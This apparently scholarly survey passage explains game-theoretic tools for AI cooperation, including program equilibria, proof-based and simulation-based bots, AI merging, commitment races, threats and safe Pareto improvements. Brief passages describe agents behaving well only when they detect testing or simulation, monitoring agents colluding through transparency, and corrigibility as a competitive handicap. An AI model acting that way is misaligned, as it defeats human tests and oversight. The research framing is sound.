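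Monderer and Tennenholtz also found that an outsider can remove a bad equilibrium by promising money, often without spending any. Geffner and colleagues describe the method, called k-implementation, as promising payments for certain outcomes so that an existing equilibrium becomes one in dominant strategies. Those outcomes then don't occur, so the outsider keeps its money. In the stag hunt, for example, a sponsor could promise 7.5 to any hunter who goes after the stag alone. Each hunter would then earn more by hunting stag whatever the other does: 9 instead of 8 if the other also hunts stag, and 7.5 instead of 7 if she doesn't. Both would hunt stag, so the sponsor would pay nothing.

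The same promise would not be free in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. A sponsor would actually have to pay each player at least 1 for cooperating with a cooperator. But a sponsor could solve the signing problem at no cost. If it promises 0.1 to any player who signs the contract when its partner refuses, signing earns 1.1 instead of 1 against a partner who refuses and 2 instead of 1 against a partner who signs. Signing is then strictly dominant, and the contract makes cooperating strictly dominant once both have signed, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium at any stage. This works only if both players believe that the sponsor would pay if it had to and that someone would enforce the contract.

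## Agents that can read each other's code or merge

Contracts and mediators need an outsider who enforces payments or makes moves on the players' behalf. Some researchers expect AI agents to manage without one, because the agents are software. Anyone who has an agent's code can read it or run a copy in advance to see what the agent will do. A program that contains a rule to cooperate if its partner does will follow that rule, while a person who promises the same thing may be lying.

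Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that game theorists developed concepts such as Nash equilibrium without mutual transparency in mind, so those concepts may be less suited to agents that can read each other's code. Organisations can also be partly transparent, as when one company reads another's bylaws, an example from Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022).

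### Submitting a program instead of an action

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program games as a model of agents that can read each other's code. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs those actions give in the original game. The model assumes that the program a player shows is the one that runs.

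A program equilibrium is an equilibrium among players who each submit a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. Write $p_1(p_2)$ for the action that player 1's program outputs after reading player 2's. The condition for player 1 is

$$u_1\big(p_1(p_2),\, p_2(p_1)\big) \ge u_1\big(p_1'(p_2),\, p_2(p_1')\big)$$

for every alternative program $p_1'$, and player 2 faces the same condition. In an ordinary game, a player who considers switching can treat the other's action as fixed. Here, player 2's program may respond to the switch, because it reads $p_1'$ instead of $p_1$. This makes cooperation possible in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

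The simplest program that achieves it cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to work by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1. If the only alternative is a program that always defects, the payoffs are the same as in the signing game in the previous section. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but a player risks nothing by submitting CliqueBot.

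CliqueBot cooperates only if its partner submits exactly the same text. If two programmers write CliqueBot separately and one adds a blank line, their programs defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

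### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Barasz and colleagues studied one they call FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Vladimir Slepnev first analysed this program in an unpublished draft. Critch and colleagues call their version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and limit its search to proofs of at most $k$ characters so that it always finishes.

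DUPOC defects against a program that always defects, because a sound proof system proves only true statements, so it can't prove that this opponent cooperates. For the same reason, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, because a short proof of that program's cooperation exists.

Its behaviour against a copy of itself is much less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. It seems that both should defect, because each would need an endless chain of proofs about proofs, which no finite search could find. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members over several talks, and around 95 per cent predicted defection.

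In fact both copies cooperate, provided $k$ is large enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box X$ for the statement "there is a proof of $X$", and $\vdash X$ for the fact that the proof system proves $X$. Then

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box X \to X), \text{ then } \vdash X.$$

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of $X$ would make $X$ true, it can prove $X$. Let $X$ be "both programs cooperate". The condition holds because each program will find any short enough proof of $X$ and then cooperate. Löb's theorem therefore implies that the proof both programs are searching for exists.

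The theorem can look like a trick, but its argument has only four steps, which Critch and colleagues set out for this case.

1. Construct a sentence, $\Psi$, which states: "If this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate." Logicians can build sentences like this by giving every sentence a number, so that a sentence about numbers can refer to itself.
2. Suppose there is a proof of $\Psi$. The proof system can check that proof, and so can also prove that $\Psi$ is provable. Combining this with what $\Psi$ states yields a proof that both programs cooperate.
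3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and do cooperate. Together with step 2, this means that if $\Psi$ is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what $\Psi$ states, so the argument up to this point is a proof of $\Psi$.
4. $\Psi$ is therefore provable, and so, by what it states, both programs cooperate.

The proof uses only one fact about the two programs' searches, that each finds a short enough proof if one exists. This avoids the infinite regress that would arise if each program had to work through the other's search step by step, since that search would include its own. The only circularity is in one finite sentence.

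The two programs don't need identical code, because the proof is about what they do. Barasz and colleagues show that versions of FairBot written in different programming languages still cooperate, and that versions using different systems of logic often do too.

One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could safely have earned 3. PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. Critch and colleagues suggest a reason to prefer PrudentBot in a population of programs: unconditional defectors survive by exploiting unconditional cooperators, so a program that drives out these cooperators also makes it harder for the defectors to survive.

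However, searching for a proof by trying every string of characters in turn takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search, so a programmer could have DUPOC try the right proof first, and two copies would then cooperate within a fraction of a second. This helps only when the programmer knows roughly what kind of opponent to expect. Cooper and colleagues raise the harder problem that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as hard to interpret as a large neural network.

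### Cooperating on a simulation

An alternative is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever reaches a decision. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed avoiding this loop with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies the result.

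Suppose two such programs meet and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a one-in-twenty chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average, and almost always within 100. The last program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back up to the two original programs, which both cooperate.

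A defector gains little from this program. With probability $\epsilon$, the program cooperates without running the simulation, and the defector gets 3. Otherwise, the program simulates the defector and copies its defection, so the defector gets 1. The defector's average is $1 + 2\epsilon$, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half.

An agent can simulate another program without understanding it, so Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof when programs are hard to interpret. But the simulated program must be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Their model guarantees this because the program receives the same input either way. An AI agent with access to the internet, a clock or its own records might notice the difference, and could then cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards.

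The method can fail with three or more players because each program then has at least two others to simulate. Each simulation starts at least $2 - 2\epsilon$ new ones on average, so for small $\epsilon$ the simulations multiply instead of dying out. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome that program games allow.

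Developers could write programs that cooperate without first agreeing on one of these methods, if each chooses one of the more flexible designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulating program and DUPOC cooperate with each other, and that a slightly modified PrudentBot cooperates with either. The simulating program does whatever its opponent does, so facing it is much like facing a copy of oneself. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

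### What program equilibria can sustain

Tennenholtz also worked out which outcomes program equilibria can produce. His result is a folk theorem, a name that comes from a similar result about repeated games which game theorists knew long before anyone published it. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, a set of payoffs $v_1, \dots, v_n$ is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by some combination of (possibly randomised) strategies, and each player must get at least its minimax payoff:

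$$v_i \ge \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(s_{-i}, a_i).$$

The right-hand side is the highest payoff that player $i$ can guarantee itself when everyone else tries to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a player can always guarantee itself 1 by defecting. The programs used to prove the theorem work like CliqueBot. Each plays its part in the agreed outcome if the others submitted the agreed programs, and otherwise punishes whoever did not.

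Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so do many other outcomes. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, so that player 1 gets 2.4 on average and player 2 gets 1.2. If player 1's program defects against any program that doesn't always cooperate with it, player 2 accepts these terms, because it would get only 1 by refusing. Mutual defection also meets the conditions. No program can earn more than 1 against a program that defects whatever code it reads, so two such programs are in equilibrium.

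Reading code therefore has the same effect as repetition, but in a single round. It adds good equilibria without removing the bad one. It also adds equilibria that favor some players over others, so players who all want to leave mutual defection may still disagree about which equilibrium to move to.

Conditional commitments require players to know a lot about each other, but Critch and colleagues argue that ordinary game theory already assumes a good deal of such knowledge. Players who meet only once can hardly settle on a Nash equilibrium unless each has some way of learning what the other will do. They could often use the same channel to show each other conditional commitments instead, and reach an outcome better than the Nash equilibrium. The argument is weaker for coordination games with an obvious solution, where players can guess each other's choices. It also requires the channel to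 show each player how its partner's choice would depend on its own, not just what the partner will do.

### Programs that surprise their designers

Critch and colleagues focus less on equilibria than on how bad people are at predicting what programs like these will do. Their main example is CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), the mirror image of DUPOC. It searches for a proof that the other program will defect, and cooperates if it finds none.

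Two CUPODs defect against each other, while two DUPOCs cooperate. This is surprising because CUPOD seems friendlier. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DUPOC does if it fails to find a proof of cooperation. Löb's theorem applies as before, but now $X$ is "both programs defect". If there is a short enough proof of $X$, each program finds it and defects, which makes $X$ true, so by the theorem such a proof exists. Two copies of either program find the proof they search for, so the outcome depends on what the program does when it finds one. DUPOC then cooperates, while CUPOD defects.

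The limit on proof length can also change the result. Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD limited to proofs of ten characters finds no proof of defection, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

The program CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's cooperation. Two copies of CIMCIC also cooperate with each other, though each might seem to be stuck waiting for the other to go first, and CIMCIC cooperates with DUPOC as well. These results don't depend on certainty. If a version of DUPOC cooperates with probability $q$ once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate with at least that probability, then when it faces a copy of itself, both copies cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$.

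Critch and colleagues compare two CUPODs to two institutions that cooperate mainly because neither understands the other, but that would defect on evidence of bad faith. If both become more transparent, each may come to expect the other to defect, and so defect itself. An institution should therefore adopt a policy more like DUPOC's before revealing its inner workings. Two institutions with such policies could inspect each other and then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Nobody would enforce the statement, and its reasoning would be circular, but signing it would give each side the evidence of cooperation that its policy requires. Staff and boards may not follow their own rules as faithfully as a program does, and nobody has tested the idea on real organisations.

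### Machine-checked answers

Critch and colleagues left ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They guessed that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but could not prove it. The obvious approach is to argue from symmetry, since swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. The symmetry might fail, though, if the proof system treats the two words differently, so that a proof about one action is slightly longer than the matching proof about the other.

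*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question with a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. The only axiom it adds is that the symbols for the actions stand for 0 and 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so DUPOC's search and CUPOD's search must either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, but DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD, the trusting program, cooperates and gets the worst payoff in the game. The result holds for every limit on proof length, but only in proof systems with this symmetry.

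Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper, concerning a program called DIMCID. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. The earlier paper states that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough search, it defects against everything. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the other defects" would automatically be true, because its first half would be false. DIMCID would find this and defect. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead it to defect, and by Löb's theorem this means that it does defect, whatever its opponent does. The mistake supports the earlier paper's own claim that such programs defy intuition.

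To guard against errors of this kind, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The code contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. The checker accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote them, but readers still have to trust that the ten basic definitions capture what they should.

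Of the 78 possible pairings among the twelve programs studied (counting each program's pairing with itself), 69 have known outcomes. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. A program sometimes needs to prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same limit as the search.

### How much the programs need to see

Program games assume that each program reads the other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have less information. In their model, a program is told only how likely it is to be facing each of several possible programs. It works out which of them it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold $\alpha$, called caution. For example, a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that its opponent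 is one it would cooperate with. Under these conditions, even a version of DUPOC can lose out to a defector, because it may mistake the defector for a cooperator.

One of their theorems shows when partial information is useless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its partner. Then pure program equilibria, in which players don't randomise over programs, can sustain only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, because the partner's program cannot reward or punish a change it cannot detect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing. If a player learns about an agent only by trying it on a set of test cases, the agent can behave well on those and badly elsewhere, so tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot distinguish them from real interactions.

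The experiments used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and several that simulate how the opponent would treat simpler programs. The payoffs were those of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, except that a program received 1 less whenever its partner defected, so mutual defection gave each program 0.

With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperated and each got a payoff of 2. In the second, they both cooperated 11 times out of 18 and each got 1.5 on average. In the third, they always defected and got 0. DUPOC was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players used it at least one-ninth of the time.

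To see which equilibrium might emerge, Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. They started 1,000 simulated populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside unconditional cooperators and a program that resembles tit for tat. Mutual defection doesn't last because DUPOC does no worse than a defector when it meets one and earns a payoff of 2 when it meets another DUPOC, so even a few DUPOCs among defectors earn more than average.

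They then blurred each program's information about its opponent in two ways, one making it hard to tell apart programs that behave alike and the other programs with similar code. They measured transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

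| Caution | Similar behaviour blurred | Similar code blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and similar behaviour blurred, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, including 1.

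Half the information can be enough for AI agents to cooperate. This is good news for anyone hoping that they will, but Duclaux and colleagues present it as a warning, because agents that are supposed to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

Either way, the results are specific to these eight programs. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with every program except one, the share of populations that reached full cooperation under full transparency fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent. One of the trolls defects against DUPOC but cooperates with unconditional defectors, so the defectors gain from playing against it. Adding two more programs brought the share back to 100 per cent. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight also depend on the unsolved problem in logic. If the answer is the opposite of what the researchers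 assumed, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency, and there is no longer a single threshold under partial transparency.

A larger worry, which follows from the paper's own theorem, is that real developers can write a program that looks like DUPOC when its code is read imperfectly but then defects. The fixed list of eight programs contains few such impostors, so the thresholds are probably too low for a setting in which people profit from writing them.

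Most current AI agents are also unlike the short programs in these studies. They run on large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that people and other agents cannot simply read, although researchers are developing techniques for inspecting them. To get around this, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, propose having a language model write each agent's strategy as ordinary source code, which other agents' language models can read and respond to. This restores much of what program games require, but it relies on a language model's interpretation of the code instead of a proof. It also gives no assurance about an agent that is free to ignore the code it has published.

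### Merging

AI agents might also merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. Wei Dai (2019) gives this example in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, and thinks AIs will probably be able to coordinate much more easily than people and on a larger scale.

Merging could let two AIs escape mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose they hand over control to a single successor that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, $w u_1 + (1-w) u_2$. With equal weights, mutual cooperation scores 2, one-sided defection 1.5 and mutual defection 1, so the successor cooperates on both sides. The bad equilibrium disappears because a single agent now makes both choices, so cooperation no longer depends on trust or punishment.

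If the first AI's weight $w$ is above two-thirds, the successor does better by defecting for the first AI and cooperating for the second, which leaves the second AI with 0. The second AI would have got 1 without the merger, so it would refuse those terms. Utility functions also have no common unit, so an AI could gain influence over the sum by multiplying all its numbers by ten, unless the other noticed. Two AIs that want to merge therefore face a bargaining problem like those in the previous section, and each still has to verify that the other has handed over control.

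Dai uses the idea to criticise a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. In a passage Dai quotes from *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares the arrival of robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, humans could live long and comfortably on their savings. According to Dai, Hanson concluded that people should work to help present-day legal institutions survive into the age of AI. Dai objects that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves, let alone the law that protects humans, so this work would probably be futile.

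His objection succeeds only if merging is easy and nearly universal. AIs that merged into a few large blocs would still need some way to settle disputes between them, and AIs that couldn't merge would need contracts and someone to enforce them. Even then, Hanson's hope would require that AIs find it useful to have humans under the same law, which doesn't follow from AIs needing law among themselves.

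Dai also concludes that if the ability to merge gives AIs a competitive advantage, safety measures that prevent merging will put the AIs that have them at a disadvantage. His example is corrigibility, which means allowing humans to shut an AI down or change how it works. A corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that isn't, because their successor cannot both accept human correction and refuse it.

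The usual objection is that there may be nothing to merge. Dai's proposal suits an AI with an explicit utility function, but researchers don't write one into current systems, and whatever values those systems have are spread across their networks in a form nobody can yet extract. Reading another AI's network might therefore reveal little about its values. On this view, suggesting that AIs add up their utility functions is no more helpful than suggesting that people do.

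Dai has two replies. First, he thinks self-improving AIs will probably end up with an explicit and stable representation of their values, because it protects them from manipulation and gradual drift and makes coordination easier. Second, AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a new AI together whose values are a compromise between theirs. The first reply is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. The second requires less of the AIs' internal structure, but each AI must be able to check that the new system has the agreed values before giving up control. If the AIs can't read each other's networks, they will have the same difficulty with the network they build.

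## How the power to commit can create new conflicts

Contracts, mediators and readable code let agents replace a bad game with a better one, but they rarely determine which better game to choose. The agents will usually prefer different ones, so their dispute moves from the original game to the choice of a new one. Geffner (2026) observes in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* that being able to compensate one another does not end the "conflict over which commitments to make".

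Suppose two agents can share 10 if they agree on a split, and get 2 each if they don't. Both gain from any split that gives each more than 2. Before they talk, each can bind itself to accept no less than 6. Assume they share equally if neither does so. If only one does, the other's best response is to accept the remaining 4. If both do, no split can satisfy both commitments, and each gets 2.

| | Partner stays flexible | Partner binds itself to 6 |
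|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Bind oneself to 6** | 6, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is a version of Chicken. An agent does better by binding itself if its partner is flexible (6 instead of 5), and by staying flexible if its partner has bound itself (4 instead of 2). The game has two equilibria in which one agent gets 6 and the other 4, and a third in which both randomise. If the partner binds itself with probability $p$, an agent gets $6 - 4p$ by binding itself and $5 - p$ by staying flexible, which are equal when $p$ is one-third. The agents then clash, with both bound, one time in nine and average 4.67 each, less than the 5 they would get if neither could commit. Larger demands make this worse. If the agents can bind themselves to 7 instead of 6, each does so two-thirds of the time, they clash four times in nine, and the average falls to 3.67.

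An agent that expects its partner to give way expects a payoff of 6, so it has no reason to agree beforehand to an equal split that gives it 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if both players of Chicken expect to win, no agreement looks beneficial to both. Even a player who expects to lose has a reason to claim that it expects to win, because the claim might get it better terms.

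### Racing to commit

If agents could see each other's commitments instantly, the second to act would know the first's demand and could give way. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes even a short time, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

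Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, also argues that consequentialist agents may want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can end in disaster. By consequentialists he means agents that choose by comparing the consequences of their options, regardless of whether someone's past malicious behaviour created those options. Such an agent will accept 4 from a partner who has already claimed 6, because refusing would leave it with 2, so it is profitable to claim 6 first.

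The race to commit first also gives agents a reason to stay ignorant. While an agent is studying its partner, the partner may commit, and once the agent learns this, its best choice is to give way. The agent may therefore do better to commit before it investigates, but then it has to choose its demand without knowing what the partner will accept. If the partner could get 5 elsewhere, for example, it will reject a demand for 6, even though it would have accepted an equal split.

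An obvious defence is a policy of rejecting any demand above 5. A partner who knows about the policy gets 2 by demanding 6 and 5 by demanding 5, so it gains nothing by moving first. The agent could also accept a demand for 6 with probability $q$. The partner would then average $2 + 4q$ from that demand, which is less than 5 as long as $q$ is below three-quarters. The agent can therefore discourage greedy demands while still making a deal most of the time.

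But this policy is itself an advance commitment, and it depends on a view about what is fair. A partner who did more of the work might consider 6 its fair share and adopt the same kind of policy around that number. The two would then clash at least some of the time, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

It is unclear whether more capable AIs could avoid commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The essay's more modest remaining claim is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, its proposed solution would keep that overlap from escalating into a disaster. Even a complete solution might come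 too late if less capable AIs, or the people who build them, had already committed to their demands.

### Credible threats

Commitment devices also make threats more effective. Suppose a threatener demands 3 from a target and threatens damage that would cost the target 10 and itself 1. Without a commitment device, a target that expects rational behaviour will refuse, because the threatener would only lose by carrying out the threat. The threat is therefore not part of any subgame perfect equilibrium.

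Jesse Clifton's 2019 research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses how such a threat can become credible. The threatener can remove its option to back down, or attach a penalty to backing down. The target must then choose between losing 3 and losing 10, so it gives in. A threatener who meets many targets can also build a reputation by carrying out its threats. Some agents may be disposed to carry out threats even without these incentives. People often reject unfair splits of a sum of money even though rejection leaves them with nothing, and Clifton thinks AI systems might acquire similar habits from training alongside other agents.

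The same commitment device can support a threat and a promise at once. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. They also worry that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more common by letting actors attach credible threats to complicated demands. Some threats usefully deter harmful behaviour, but automating them is also dangerous. A commitment may only be credible if no human can intervene, which gives actors a reason to hand the decision to an AI. If a warning system then raises a false alarm, for example on a nuclear submarine, nobody can stop the response.

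### Shared goals, different equilibria

Developers might try to prevent this by agreeing on what their agents should jointly aim for. Suppose two developers both instruct their agents to maximise the total that the two sides receive. In the example above, every complete split of the 10 has the same total, so a split of 6 and 4 is as good as one of 4 and 6. If the developers train their agents separately, each agent might learn the equilibrium in which it takes 6 and the other takes 4. When the agents meet, both demand 6 and each gets 2. Both are following equilibria that maximise the agreed goal, but the equilibria are different. Testing either agent with copies trained to play the other role would not have revealed the problem.

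A more specific goal, such as an equal split, would help here. But in less symmetrical cases, developers may disagree about whether to equalise payoffs, gains over the fallback or something else.

Clifton suggests that agents make more careful commitments. Instead of demanding 6 outright, an agent could bind itself to hold out only if its partner refuses a particular compromise. Both agents should prefer this to the original contest if the compromise gives each more than it expects from the contest. If each expects its payoff in the randomised equilibrium, 4.67, then any split that gives each agent between 4.67 and 5.33 qualifies. But if the agents use different rules to select the compromise, or estimate the payoffs slightly differently, their compromises won't match and they clash anyway. Clifton therefore thinks it may be more robust to commit to a longer procedure, such as taking turns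 to make offers.

Agents can also come into conflict because they start with different beliefs. In the threat example, suppose the target isn't sure whether the threatener has bound itself. If the target refuses, it loses 10 if the threatener is bound and nothing otherwise, so it should pay the 3 only if it thinks the probability that the threatener is bound is above 30 per cent. If the threatener thinks the target's estimate is 50 per cent, it will commit itself and expect payment. If the estimate is actually 20 per cent, the target will refuse, the threatener's device will carry out the threat, and both will lose.

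This could not happen if they shared the same estimate and knew that they did. If the shared estimate were above 30 per cent, the target would pay, and if it were below, the threatener would see no point in committing. Asking the agents for their estimates won't produce a shared one, because a target gains by understating its own. The developers could instead agree in advance on a rule for calculating the probability from public evidence. Clifton also considers letting a trusted third party estimate disputed quantities, though the two sides would then have to agree on whom to trust.

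### Making a clash less costly

The main reply to these problems is to reduce the damage the dispute does without resolving it. In the running example, the agents could keep their demands of 6 but agree that if they clash, each will get 3 instead of 2. Their combined gain of 2 comes out of the 6 that a clash would otherwise waste. Such an agreement is a safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni describes as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off regardless of their original strategies. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair.

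*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the idea with two parties who are about to fight over some territory. They could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war. Neither gives up any advantage, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

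Clifton's agenda describes a version for threats called surrogate goals. A target adopts an additional goal that it doesn't really value and that is slightly easier to threaten than its real ones. A rational threatener then threatens the surrogate, and if the target refuses to give in, the threatener destroys something the target never cared about. This works only if the threatener believes the target will give in about as often to protect the surrogate as to protect its real goals. The target may also be tempted to keep adding surrogates, each protecting the one before it and slightly easier to threaten, until it ends up giving away much more.

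A similar difficulty affects the agreement to get 3 each. It makes a clash less harmful, so demanding 6 becomes less risky. In the randomised equilibrium of the new game, each agent binds itself half the time instead of a third of the time. They clash one time in four instead of one in nine, and the average payoff falls from 4.67 to 4.5. The agreement is safe only if the agents leave their demands unchanged.

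Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by changing the whole game at once. They look for a new game in which every payoff $v$ of a player becomes $mv + b$, with $m$ above zero, so that each player ranks its options, including risky ones, exactly as before. They then assume that players would play both games in the same way. If every outcome of the new game is at least as good for both players as the matching outcome of the old one, and some are better, the players can accept it without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise. One of their examples is this version of Chicken:

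| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The improvement is possible because the second player has a third option, conceding, which gives it 0 and the first player 8. It would never concede on its own, since swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than the 6 available from any outcome in the table, so the players can use it to raise both payoffs by dividing the total through side payments.

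In the new game, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve" as a token with no direct effect. The players have already committed to the actions and payments that follow from each pair of tokens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied these token games in an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), and found that deciding whether a safe improvement exists can be computationally hard. They now show that a computer can decide this efficiently when payments are allowed.

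Their theorem also implies that payments alone cannot produce such a game in the example with 10 to share. When one agent or neither binds itself, the agents already share the full 10, so neither can gain without the other losing. For cases like this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose having an outsider place a bet. The agents commit to share the 10 whatever happens, except that if their tokens clash, they keep only 2 each and pay the other 6 to whoever holds a certain security. They sell the security in advance and divide the price. An outsider who expects a clash one time in nine would pay up to 0.67 for it. At that price, each agent gets another 0.33, which brings its average to 5. The agents get this money however the game turns out, so it doesn't change their incentives.

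The agents must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also must not learn the price until they have played, and the buyer must have no influence on them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their other methods on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because payments can redistribute the gains in many ways.

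### When agents would agree to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether self-interested agents would choose to adopt a safe improvement. In their program game, each player picks the program with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about the other's program. These beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can clash. A player can also add a renegotiation routine, which computes what the two original programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both players' routines select the same improvement, the players get that improvement. Otherwise, they get the result of the original programs.

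They prove that adding a renegotiation routine never lowers a player's expected payoff, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. If the programs don't renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would have treated the original program without the routine. Indifferent players must also choose to renegotiate, which seems reasonable because it might help. The proof compares the same program with and without the routine, so it doesn't rule out that a player will choose a more aggressive program in the first place because it expects renegotiation to limit the damage from a clash.

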